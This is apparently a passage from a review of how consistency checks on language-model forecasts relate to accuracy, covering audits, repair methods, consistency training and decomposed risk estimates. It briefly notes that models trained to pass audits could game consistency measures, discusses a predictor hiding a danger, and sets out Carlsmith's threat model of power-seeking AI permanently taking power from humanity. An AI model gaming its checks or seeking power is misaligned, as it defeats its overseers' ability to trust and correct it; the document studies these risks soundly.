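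The correlations are based on only about 14 forecasters for the site questions and 12 for the news questions, and several of these were the same model with a different prompt. Even if all were independent, the true correlation for negation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.86 on the site questions and from −0.77 to 0.27 on the news questions. The correlation for the conditional check is harder to attribute to chance, with a range of about 0.76 to 0.97. But this was the best result of ten checks, and picking the best tends to exaggerate it. On the news questions, the correlation was lower, at 0.71.

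A correlation across models may also just reflect general ability, since newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, including arithmetic with probabilities and forecasting. To test this, Paleka and colleagues compared the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The trader's average profit over all ten checks had only slightly higher correlations with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49. A second measure, based on whether a conflict is larger than random error in a forecaster's estimates would explain, had clearly higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66.

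So a user may learn something about accuracy from an audit that an exam score doesn't show, but probably less than one would expect from a correlation of 0.92. If strong models are both more consistent and more accurate, the correlation can help somebody choose between models. A user with one model needs to know whether that model's inconsistent answers are its inaccurate ones, and the correlation doesn't establish that. Potash did find this link in individual questions.

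Comparing a model with its earlier self, before and after training, avoids some of these problems. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news, rewarding it for correct answers and well-judged probabilities but not for consistency. Its accuracy and calibration improved, and its violations shrank on most of the checks from Paleka and colleagues, but its negation violations grew by 46%. Both studies therefore suggest that negation, the easiest check to run, is a poor guide to accuracy. Better forecasting seems to bring more consistency in most respects, but this doesn't show that more consistency brings better forecasting. When Paleka and colleagues corrected a forecaster's inconsistencies directly, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

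Access to news doesn't remove the inconsistencies. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* audited GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model, with a search tool. The paper reports a mean squared error of 0.047 for an event and its opposite, so the two probabilities typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. When three or more outcomes covered every possibility, the total was typically off by 47 points. Squaring gives the worst cases extra weight, but these errors are still large for a system that can look things up. Searching may have contributed to them, because the model researched each question separately and could find different evidence each time.

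### The largest sure profit on stock returns

A fixed list of checks can miss conflicts that appear only when many answers are taken together. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this by choosing events whose logical relations are completely known and using a computer to search every possible combination of bets.

The events concern a stock's return on the next trading day. The prompt gives the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, but usually not the company's name. The next return, z, falls into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1". The model gives a probability for each event in a separate conversation.

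The search is a *linear programme*, a standard method for finding the best choice when the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i and bᵢ the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 if it doesn't. The programme finds

the largest possible value of the smallest profit, min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ),

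given that the stakes, ignoring their signs, add up to no more than 1.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to a return between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to a return between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor can therefore buy a third of a ticket that pays $1 on each of the two narrow ranges and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The purchases cost $0.2611 and the sale brings in $0.2722. Any payout on a narrow range cancels the payout owed on the wide one, so the bettor keeps $0.0111 whatever the return is.

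The sure profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Making them coherent requires changing at least one of them by at least that amount, and none needs to change by more. In the example, raising the probabilities of both narrow ranges by 1.11 points and lowering that of the wide one by the same amount closes the gap. Since the true probabilities are coherent, at least one of the model's answers must be wrong by 1.11 points or more.

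Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-date pairs. The average sure profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models still ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The narrow range of Brier scores probably reflects the stock market more than the models. Tomorrow's return is almost unpredictable, so knowledge hardly helps. A forecaster who used a bell curve for every stock would expect a score of about 0.205 if returns followed that curve. When nobody can do much better than that, models differ mainly in how many avoidable mistakes they make with the probabilities, and these mistakes also make their answers inconsistent. The correlation, 0.91 here, may therefore be much lower for elections or court cases, where a well-informed forecaster has an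 advantage.

### How the questions affect the result

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, which was among the most consistent models in their early tests. One set of prompts added a remark that should make no difference, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of these remarks made the answers significantly less consistent. An expression of optimism and a layperson's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% reduced consistency the most. The sure profit could rise about tenfold, but only to about two percentage points.

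Relevant information could also increase inconsistency. Naming the company raised it a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. A model that reads the same headline in 14 separate conversations can draw a slightly different conclusion each time.

The results for base rates are more directly relevant to decomposed estimates. Answers became more consistent when the prompt stated how often past returns had fallen into each range. They became much less consistent when the prompt instead told the model to count the returns itself, start from those proportions and then apply its judgement. Both prompts encourage the model to use base rates, but the second makes it redo the counting and adjusting in every conversation, which is another reason to let a program do the arithmetic.

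Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers less consistent. Much as Filbry and colleagues found, the model could evidently produce coherent probabilities when given every question at once, so an audit has to ask each question in a separate prompt.

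Averaging up to five answers to the same question helped only a little, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs.

Inconsistency increased when the questions also covered combinations of two stocks or several days. Having more answers to compare doesn't fully explain the increase, because in a further test with the same number of questions in each set, answers were still less consistent on the sets with tighter logical links. A sure profit of 0.002 on one set of events therefore can't be compared directly with 0.002 on another.

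Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. The sure profits were 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008, roughly four times the figure for the next day but no higher at ten years than at two. These questions were also worded differently and assumed that the company would still be listed, so the longer time horizon may not explain the whole difference. The experiment shows that an audit can produce an immediate result for a question about 2035.

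### Answers that lean towards 50%

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested four early models on 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. The models' errors followed a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. Rules with an extra probability on one side failed in a predictable direction, but rules with equal numbers of probabilities on both sides held fairly well on average, so checks that use only balanced rules can miss a serious bias. Larger models were more consistent, but none was fully coherent.

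One would expect this pattern if every answer leaned towards 50%. Suppose the correct probabilities are 30% for A, 40% for B, 20% for both and 50% for at least one. A forecaster that reports 10 percentage points plus four fifths of the correct probability would give 34%, 42%, 26% and 50%.

The and-or check compares 34% + 42% with 26% + 50%. Both sides equal 76%, so the forecaster passes even though three of the four answers are wrong. The bias cancels because it affects two probabilities on each side. The but check also needs the probability of B without A, which the forecaster reports as 26% instead of the correct 20%. It compares 34% + 26% = 60% with 50%, and the bias shows up as a ten-point gap.

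*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) found a related bias in Jev, a "typed-decision" model. This newer kind of system answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. The audit used 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three possible labels. The sum of Jev's probabilities that a label applied and that it did not differed from 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, the average gap was 12.2 points when it stated its probabilities and 29.3 points when the researchers calculated them from how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". The size of a model's inconsistency can therefore depend heavily on how researchers obtain its probabilities.

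When asked about each label separately, Jev gave the three labels probabilities that added up to 114% on average. Exactly one label is right for each text, so calibrated probabilities would average a third, but Jev's averaged 38%. Li and colleagues could therefore conclude, without knowing the correct labels, that its answers to this kind of question were too high on average. Repeating the questions produced differences only about a fifth as large as Jev's negation errors, so chance variation isn't the main cause of those errors.

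### The forecaster who always says 50%

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that answers 50% to every question. It uses no knowledge of the world, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, and rewording a question never changes its answer. It passes seven of their ten checks, failing only the "but" check, where 50% + 50% should equal 50%, and the two conditional checks, where 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 should each equal 0.5. On the news questions, these three checks also had the highest correlations with accuracy. This may be a coincidence, but a check is plausibly less informative if a forecaster can pass it by always answering 50%.

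This trick is harder when there are more checks. In the audit by Andrews and Sarkar, the constant forecaster would give 50% to each of the four ranges, for a total of 200%. The sure profit from betting against it would be 0.25, a worse result than any of the 15 models had. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster could hardly pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent picture of the world.

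But a forecaster's probabilities can be consistent and still useless. A forecaster could treat every basic question as the toss of a separate fair coin and work out the rest correctly. It would give 50% to A, 50% to B, 50% to B given A, 25% to both and 75% to at least one. This forecaster would pass all ten checks and still have a Brier score of 0.25 on the basic questions. No further check of the same kind would expose it, because its probabilities come from a single coherent distribution. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by 150% tomorrow is also coherent.

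Real models are unlikely to toss coins, but one mistaken belief can shift all of a model's answers together, as it might for the coherent model that gave the bill an 81% chance. Training a model to pass audits could make the problem worse, because the model can pass by shifting every answer to match a wrong belief.

A failed audit sets a minimum on a forecaster's error. If the sure profit is 0.20, at least one probability is off by 20 percentage points or more. If the forecaster passes, its error could still be any size, including zero, even after thousands of checks on questions about 2050.

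## Trials of making forecasts consistent, and their costs

When an audit shows that a model's forecasts conflict, the user can adjust them or a developer can train the model to make fewer conflicting ones. Either method usually makes the forecasts more consistent, but it is less clear that it makes them more accurate. Researchers have studied adjustment longer, because they tried it on people's forecasts before those of language models.

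### Adjusting people's probabilities

Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy (2013) asked people to estimate the probability of an event and of a few logically related events. They adjusted each person's answers to a nearby consistent set, then averaged across people, giving less weight to those whose original answers were less consistent. In data from two studies, the weighted average was up to 30% more accurate than a plain average of the original forecasts.

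Suppose Ann gives the bill a 70% chance of passing and a 34% chance of failing, while Ben gives 50% and 90%. The plain average for passing is 60%. The nearest consistent pairs are 68% and 32% for Ann and 30% and 70% for Ben, so the average after adjustment is 49%. If Ann gets nine times Ben's weight because her answers needed little correction, the average is 64%. The weighting assumes that consistent people know more, but Wright and colleagues found no close relationship between consistency and knowledge in their 1988 experiment.

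Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave intelligence analysts a problem with several competing hypotheses and known correct probabilities. Analysts who had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a structured method that intelligence agencies recommend, were slightly less accurate and less consistent than analysts without the training. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the mean absolute error fell by 61%.

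That figure covers both steps, and averaging across people usually reduces error by itself. But if every analyst's probabilities add up to 120%, their averages do too, and only the adjustment can correct that error.

### Repair by formula

Paleka and colleagues automated this kind of adjustment for language models in a program called ArbitrageForecaster. For the bill, using the check on an event and its opposite, it would work like this:

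1. The program asks a model for the chance that the bill passes. The model answers 30%.
2. Another call writes the opposite question, and the program asks the model for the chance that the bill does not pass. The model answers 80%.
3. The program finds the prices that would give the imaginary trader from the audits the largest guaranteed profit. These prices are consistent with each other, here about 25% and 75%.
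4. The program reports 25% as the new forecast.

An 80% chance of failing implies a 20% chance of passing, and the formula averages 30% and 20% in log-odds to get about 25%. If the program runs another check, the 25% gets twice the weight of a single answer because it already combines two. Otherwise the last check would have too much influence.

The new forecasts can still conflict. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. The program averages 50% and 60% and reports about 55% for the original question. It averages 60% and 70% and reports about 65% for the first rewording, so the two reports are still ten points apart. A second round averages 55% and 65% and gives 60% for the original question.

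Extra rounds are expensive because each call in one round becomes a full run of the program in the next. With all ten checks, one round takes 49 calls per question, and r rounds take 49 to the power r. Paleka and colleagues estimated the cost of one round and of four rounds with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model. The figures below for two and three rounds follow from the same prices.

| Rounds | Calls per question | Cost per question |
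|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | $0.02 |
| 2 | 2,401 | about $1 |
| 3 | 117,649 | about $50 |
| 4 | 5,764,801 | about $2,500 |

They therefore tested only a few versions, each built on one or two checks. The results are for GPT-4o-mini on questions from news articles, after four rounds. (The expected-evidence version instead applied its check four times in a row, with a new related question each time.)

| Check used for repair | Failures of that check | Failures of the conditional check | Brier score |
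|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6%, 27% → 2% | 98% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 87% | 0.173 |

Every version improved on the check it was built on, but not reliably on the others. Repair by negation made the forecasts much more consistent on the negation check but less accurate. This doesn't contradict the accuracy theorem, because the Brier score here covers only the original question. Perhaps the model judged the negated questions badly, and averaging carried those errors into the forecasts for the original questions.

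The expected-evidence version is the most relevant to decomposition. It combines a direct estimate with a scenario estimate, which is calculated from the chance of another event and the chances of the headline event with and without it. Applying it once lowered the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.172, and further applications made little difference. But a single application uses four answers instead of one. Three rounds of paraphrase repair also average four answers, without splitting the question, and reached 0.174, so most of the gain may have come from averaging.

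Paleka and colleagues concluded that making forecasts consistent did not reliably improve their accuracy. They suggest comparing the expected-evidence version with a model that simply considers the same related questions before it answers. Without that comparison or margins of error, the result is only weak evidence for combining a scenario estimate with a direct one.

### Repair by judgement

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* describes a repair that relies on a language model's judgement. FutureSearch builds forecasting agents, and its reviewing model looks for forecasts that obey the laws of probability but make no sense together. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that Russia invades Austria. The second event implies the first and has the lower probability, so the forecasts pass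 the consequence check. But together they imply an 88% chance that Russia invades Austria if it invades any such country. A sensible repair raises the 8% a little and lowers the 7% a lot.

The company tested this on nine agents that had all forecast the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The outcomes were already known, but the agents could search only a frozen copy of the web from before the forecast date. The reviewing model went through the forecasts in date order, grouped related questions by theme and revised the forecasts that were inconsistent. It could use only questions that the agent could already have seen.

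The repair moved forecasts by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question for the most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, and 2.04 points for the least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5. These were also the most and least accurate of the nine agents. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85, but with so few agents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97.

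All nine agents became more accurate after the repair, though not by much.

| Agent built on | Fall in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 | Yes, p < 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.5 with its vendor's agent software | 0.0017 | Yes, p < 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with its vendor's agent software | 0.0014 | No |
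| Three other agents | between 0.0003 and 0.0014 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0003 | No |

The average gain was 0.0048 on the forecasts that the repair changed. This implies that it changed about a third of the forecasts, typically by three to six points. Less consistent agents tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. A gain of 0.003 is small, but FutureSearch notes that it roughly equals the gap between second and fourth place on its leaderboard.

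FutureSearch was evaluating its own product on its own benchmark, so independent replication would be valuable. The gain may also have little to do with consistency. A model that reviews related questions together can use what an agent learned about one question to improve the forecast on another. It also gives a second opinion on each forecast, which can help even without related questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* found a gain of this second kind when a repair step read ten separate runs of the same question. To isolate the effect of a second opinion, FutureSearch could have the same reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the others.

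The same problem affects the consistency ranking. The number of points moved measures how far an agent's forecasts are from the reviewing model's own judgement. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents that disagree with it will tend to be less accurate, even if their own forecasts are consistent with each other. FutureSearch points out that its measure statistically separates 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for Brier scores. This shows that the measure is precise, but not that it measures consistency rather than agreement with the reviewer.

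### Why the two repairs gave different results

ArbitrageForecaster treats the forecasts for a question and its opposite as equally reliable, and it changes every forecast that conflicts even slightly with another. It would not change the 8% and 7% for Russia, since they break no rule. FutureSearch's reviewer can decide that the figure for Austria is wrong and leave sound forecasts alone.

The two also had different information. ArbitrageForecaster's related questions were new, and GPT-4o-mini answered them without access to news. FutureSearch's agents had read dozens of pages for each forecast, so combining forecasts also combined research. FutureSearch's repair could also do much less damage, because it made only small changes to forecasts that were already good. The two results are therefore compatible. Forcing numbers to agree by formula is unreliable when some of them are poor, while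 a capable model that rereads a set of well-researched forecasts can improve them slightly.

### Training models to be consistent

Repairing inconsistent forecasts takes extra computation on every question. If training could make a model consistent, users would need only a single call per question. Andrews proposes using the largest sure profit from a Dutch book as a training penalty, which a developer could add to the usual training objective. Forecasts of 60% for an event and 60% for its opposite would get a penalty of 0.10, and forecasts of 55% and 55% would get 0.05.

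The penalty is zero for 50% and 50%, for 60% and 40%, and for 1% and 99%. Training on it alone could lead to any of these pairs, so Andrews recommends using it only alongside other training signals. He also suggests presenting each problem in several wordings, so that the penalty covers conflicts between the answers, and having a second model look for problems that expose inconsistencies. He does not report testing the penalty.

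In a related proposal, as Andrews describes it, Pres and colleagues (2026) argue that many things developers want from language models amount to consistency across related inputs, and that training should target it directly, through strict constraints or softer penalties. Training for accuracy can also make forecasts more consistent without targeting consistency, as Chandak and colleagues found for most checks other than negation.

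Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models on a form of consistency called the *martingale property*. A forecaster has this property if its current probability equals the probability it expects, on average, to hold later. Someone who says 30% today and expects to say 40% tomorrow should say 40% now. This is the scenario rule with possible future beliefs as the scenarios.

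The researchers had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, seeing its earlier answers each time. Suppose it first gives option A a 60% chance and option B 40%, but would give A 80% after answering A and 50% after answering B. A's average probability after one answer is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%, up from 60% without any new information. In their tests, most of this drift occurred within about the first five answers, and the probabilities then settled. They trained the model to bring its early probabilities closer to its later ones.

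This greatly reduced drift in two small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed within about a percentage point of its accuracy on the plain question, but the effect on its calibration depended on the set-up. The table shows the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The trained model's prompt included one or five answers the model had given to the same question when asked normally.

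| Question set | Plain question | Trained, one earlier answer | Trained, five earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.246 | 0.123 | 0.157 |
| Science | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.085 |
| Common sense | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.067 |

Calibration improved on all three sets with five earlier answers, but with only one earlier answer it worsened on two. Kim and colleagues accept that less drift doesn't guarantee better calibration, and that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct.

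*MDN-VJEPA* (2026) also trained direct predictions, made in one jump, and predictions built by chaining single steps to agree with each other. It used world models, which predict how the state of an environment changes, rather than language models. In one test, training for agreement made the chained predictions more accurate and the direct ones slightly less accurate. In a more controlled test, the two moved closer in all five runs while the accuracy of the direct predictions stayed about the same. The training adjusted the chained predictions towards the direct ones, which also learned separately from real outcomes. Without that separate learning, the two could have come to agree while both were wrong.

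### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would produce both kinds of estimate. Its predictor gives the probability that a statement is true, either directly or by averaging over possible explanations. For the bill, its Explainer component might generate the statement that the head of government endorses the bill. If the predictor gives this statement a 30% chance, it treats it as true in about 30% of its samples and false in the rest. Its average forecast for the bill then approaches the scenario estimate, 35% in the earlier example.

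Both routes are meant to estimate the same probability, the one Bayes's rule would give from a fixed body of data and a neutral starting point. The training objective must reach zero only at that probability. Perfect training would therefore make the two routes agree, but the objective would still penalize them if they agreed on a wrong probability, whereas Andrews's penalty would be zero in that case.

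Bengio and colleagues also expect consistency to make the system safer. If the predictor's explanation for a low estimate of harm doesn't support that estimate, its stated probabilities will conflict, and the objective will penalise them. To hide a danger, the predictor would have to get many related probabilities wrong in a coordinated way. In their illustration, a harmful plan needs 10,000 misjudgements, each with a 1% chance, so the chance of them all occurring is 1 in 10^20,000. They acknowledge that this calculation assumes independent errors, although their theorem does not. One mistaken belief can shift many of a model's answers together, so the figure is a poor estimate of the risk in a real system.

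The proposal contains requirements and proofs but no test results. Its argument for accuracy holds only with enough data and computing power for the predictor to approach the target. Bengio and colleagues expect a real predictor will never be perfectly consistent.

### What consistency costs

Checking a direct estimate against K scenarios, as Potash did, takes 1 + 2K calls, so two scenarios require 5 calls and five scenarios require 11. Asking every question in three wordings, to separate real conflicts from noise, raises the total for five scenarios to 33. A user can save one call by calculating the last scenario's probability from the others, but can't then check whether the model's scenario probabilities add up to 100%. Calls cost almost nothing for a small model answering from memory. A single forecast from FutureSearch's agents, which research each question for several minutes, costs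 about a dollar.

Repairing an inconsistency can also make a good estimate less accurate. Suppose the bill has a 30% chance and the direct estimate is exactly right, but a poorly judged part makes the decomposed estimate 50%. Averaging the two in log-odds gives about 40%, and the expected Brier score rises from 0.210 to 0.219. Giving more weight to the more reliable kind of estimate would help, but this requires a record of how accurate each kind has been. Automated repair also adds new mistakes. In eight of FutureSearch's revisions, the reviewing model recorded a different number from the one it had reached in its reasoning, usually only that number's first digit. The company corrected these mistakes before scoring.

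A model can also improve on a consistency measure without improving its forecasts. Repair by negation cut the average negation violation from 0.036 to 0.004, but the average over all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046 and accuracy fell. Training could exploit this gap between measured consistency and forecast quality much more thoroughly than a fixed formula. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random and having an adversary write checks that the model is likely to fail. This would make it harder to game particular checks, but it can't detect a mistaken belief that shifts all the answers consistently.

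The least obvious drawback of making forecasts consistent is that it can remove a warning of error. In Potash's tests, direct answers that differed widely from decomposed ones tended to be much less accurate. After a repair, the user can still see this gap by keeping the original answers, but a model trained for agreement may not produce a gap at all. A small gap could then mean that both estimates are good or only that the model has learned to make them match, and a developer would need resolved questions to find out which.

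### A worked example

A check is worth its cost if the better forecast saves more money than the check costs. Suppose a company makes many decisions like whether to prepare for the bill. If an event happens and the company is unprepared, it loses $10,000. Preparing prevents the loss and costs between $0 and $10,000, with every amount equally likely. The company prepares whenever the forecast probability is higher than the cost of preparing divided by $10,000.

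On these assumptions, imperfect forecasts cost the company an average of half the Brier score times $10,000. For example, if the forecast is 30% and the event happens, the company was unprepared whenever preparing would have cost more than $3,000. Averaged over all possible preparation costs, the avoidable loss is (1 − 0.3)²/2 × $10,000 = $2,450, which is half the Brier score of 0.49 times $10,000. Lowering the Brier score by 0.001 therefore saves an average of $5 per decision.

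Now suppose each forecast costs $1 and the company checks every question with five scenarios, which adds ten calls, or $10. Assume that the check, much like FutureSearch's repair, lowers the Brier score by 0.0048 on a third of the questions and has no effect on the rest. The average gain is 0.0016, worth $8, so the company loses $2 per decision by checking every question.

If a $1 screening call could pick out the right third of the questions, the average cost per question would fall to $1 + $10/3 = $4.33, and the company would gain $3.67 per question after costs. Real screening would miss some of these questions and flag others needlessly. The size of the loss matters more. If being unprepared costs $100,000, checking every question gains an average of $80 per question and costs $10. If being unprepared costs $1,000, the gain is only $0.80, which is less than the cost of the screening call,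 so even perfect screening isn't worth paying for.

These figures assume that the check helps. If it raised the Brier score by 0.016, as repair by negation did, it would cost the company $80 per decision at the original stakes, plus the price of the calls. The company should also consider spending the $10 on ten more forecasts of the headline question. The repair step that used ten runs of the same question lowered the Brier score by 0.014, which would be worth $70 per decision here.

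## Cases of risk estimated step by step

Rare and unprecedented risks, such as human extinction, don't provide the hundreds of outcomes available for scoring forecasts about bills. The evidence about direct and decomposed estimates of these risks therefore comes mostly from individual cases in which forecasters published their estimates of the parts along with the total. These cases can show how strongly a total depends on its parts and where two forecasters disagree, but not which kind of estimate is more accurate, because few have an outcome yet and a single outcome would be weak evidence.

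### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with disastrous results for its long-term future. The estimate concerns systems that make plans, understand what they would gain by having power over people, and are better than the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the question into six steps, gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

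| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | The same with each step's odds × 1.5 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 74% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 74% | 25% |
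| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 97% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **11%** | **0.2%** |

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so it's unclear which steps changed, but no step needed to change much. Multiplying the odds of every step by 1.5 raises a 40% step to 50% and an 80% step to 86%, and the total more than doubles to 11%. Dividing the odds by 1.5 instead lowers the total to 2%. Adding five percentage points to each of the first five steps and two to the last raises the original total to 8%.

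Shifts like these matter most when they all go in the same direction. If Carlsmith's errors were typically a factor of 1.5 in the odds of each step but independent, the total would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If he was too optimistic or too pessimistic throughout, it would be wrong by a factor of more than 2. His own account suggests that his errors went in the same direction. He reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. When he used low figures for every step and then high ones, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%.

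Carlsmith chose all six figures himself, could see their product, and tried to keep his numbers consistent, so the 5% is also not strictly a decomposed estimate. He checked it against a three-step version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. But he warned that this did little to remove any bias, because he had got used to thinking in six steps.

### The superforecasters' total and their parts

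Good Judgment later asked superforecasters the same six questions. They answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and revised their answers. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The figures in the table are medians of the final forecasts.

The superforecasters also directly estimated the probability that all six steps would happen, with a median of 1%. This is about five times the product of their six medians, 0.2%, a residual of +1.6 in log-odds. A route outside the six steps can't easily explain the gap, because the overall question was about the same steps.

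Some or all of the gap between a group's direct and calculated estimates could come from taking medians. Suppose three forecasters judge a two-step event. One gives the steps 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. If they are coherent, their direct estimates for the whole event are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. The group's direct estimate is then nine times its calculated one, even though every forecaster is coherent. A test for incoherence therefore has to compare the two estimates separately for each forecaster.

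In its survey, Good Judgment asked each superforecaster whether the product of their answers differed from the total they would have given directly, and in which direction. Earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report had answered the same six questions, and nine of them gave a figure for every step as well as a total. For eight of the nine, the total is within about one percentage point of the product, so these reviewers probably just multiplied their figures for the steps. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave 65% overall and steps that multiply to 44%. One of his objections to the report was that estimates with many stages tend to come out too low.

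If the superforecasters' gap reflects a real conflict in their judgement, it is hard to know which figure to correct. They may have set the probabilities of some steps too low because they didn't fully imagine the earlier steps happening. But 1% is also a natural answer for someone who thinks an event is very unlikely, and people seldom distinguish carefully between 1% and 0.2% when asked for a direct estimate.

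The steps are more useful for locating disagreements. Carlsmith's total was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, but the totals don't show where they disagreed. The superforecasters gave the first three steps, which cover whether dangerous systems would be built, a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They gave the last three, which cover what would follow, 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The largest difference was over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human power, which Carlsmith put at 40% and they put at 5%.

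Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He hadn't found the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to them on long-term questions, where their record is less established. He also regards the last step as largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill may not help. If the superforecasters had used his 95% for that step, the product of their estimates would still have been only 0.5%.

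### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, in an article that described six stages at which his campaign could fail. Trump won the nomination the following year. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky treats Silver's article as a clear example of a general mistake: a forecaster lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability and ends up with an overall probability that is far too low. A 2% chance over six stages implies an average of about 52% per stage.

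Yudkowsky's first criticism, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that forecasters multiply the probabilities of successive stages without estimating each one on the assumption that all the earlier stages have succeeded. A Trump who has already won a string of primaries is a much stronger candidate than the one Silver could see in August 2015, and Yudkowsky suspects that Silver was picturing the August 2015 candidate at every stage.

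People are also reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, which lowers the total more as stages are added. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* looks at late March 2016, when prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That is roughly equivalent to an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention if he did. A forecaster who has read about human overconfidence may hesitate to write 90%, but six stages have to average about 95% to give a total of 75%. Somebody who never goes above 80% for any stage can't give a ten-stage event more than an 11% chance, however likely it is.

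An event can also happen without passing through the listed stages, and Carlsmith accepts that this is true of his own estimate. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy them by accident. He therefore calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such scenarios. The fault-tree experiments showed that people tend to give omitted causes too little weight, so this allowance may be too small.

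Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that figure is much too low. One of his objections is that Carlsmith breaks catastrophe into a chain of required steps, when survival is what needs many things to go right. If survival depends on five things, and a cautious forecaster gives each an 80% chance given the others before it, survival has a 33% chance and catastrophe 67%. The same caution applied to a chain of steps toward catastrophe would make catastrophe look unlikely. Carlsmith did reword his six steps as reasons for optimism, but he kept the matching probabilities, so the answer had to be the same.

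The main reply is that multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct. If the answer is wrong, either an input is wrong or the chain omits a route to the outcome, and a critic should be able to say which. Carlsmith adds that people who forecast a conclusion directly, or in very few steps, can overlook how many things must happen for it to be true. Some events do require many conditions. Even if multiplying the steps' probabilities is biased, other methods may be no better.

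Reluctance to give extreme figures can also greatly inflate an estimate when it combines separate routes to the same outcome. If a forecaster thinks of ten independent ways for a disaster to happen and gives each 5%, because a lower figure would sound overconfident, the probability of at least one happening is about 40%.

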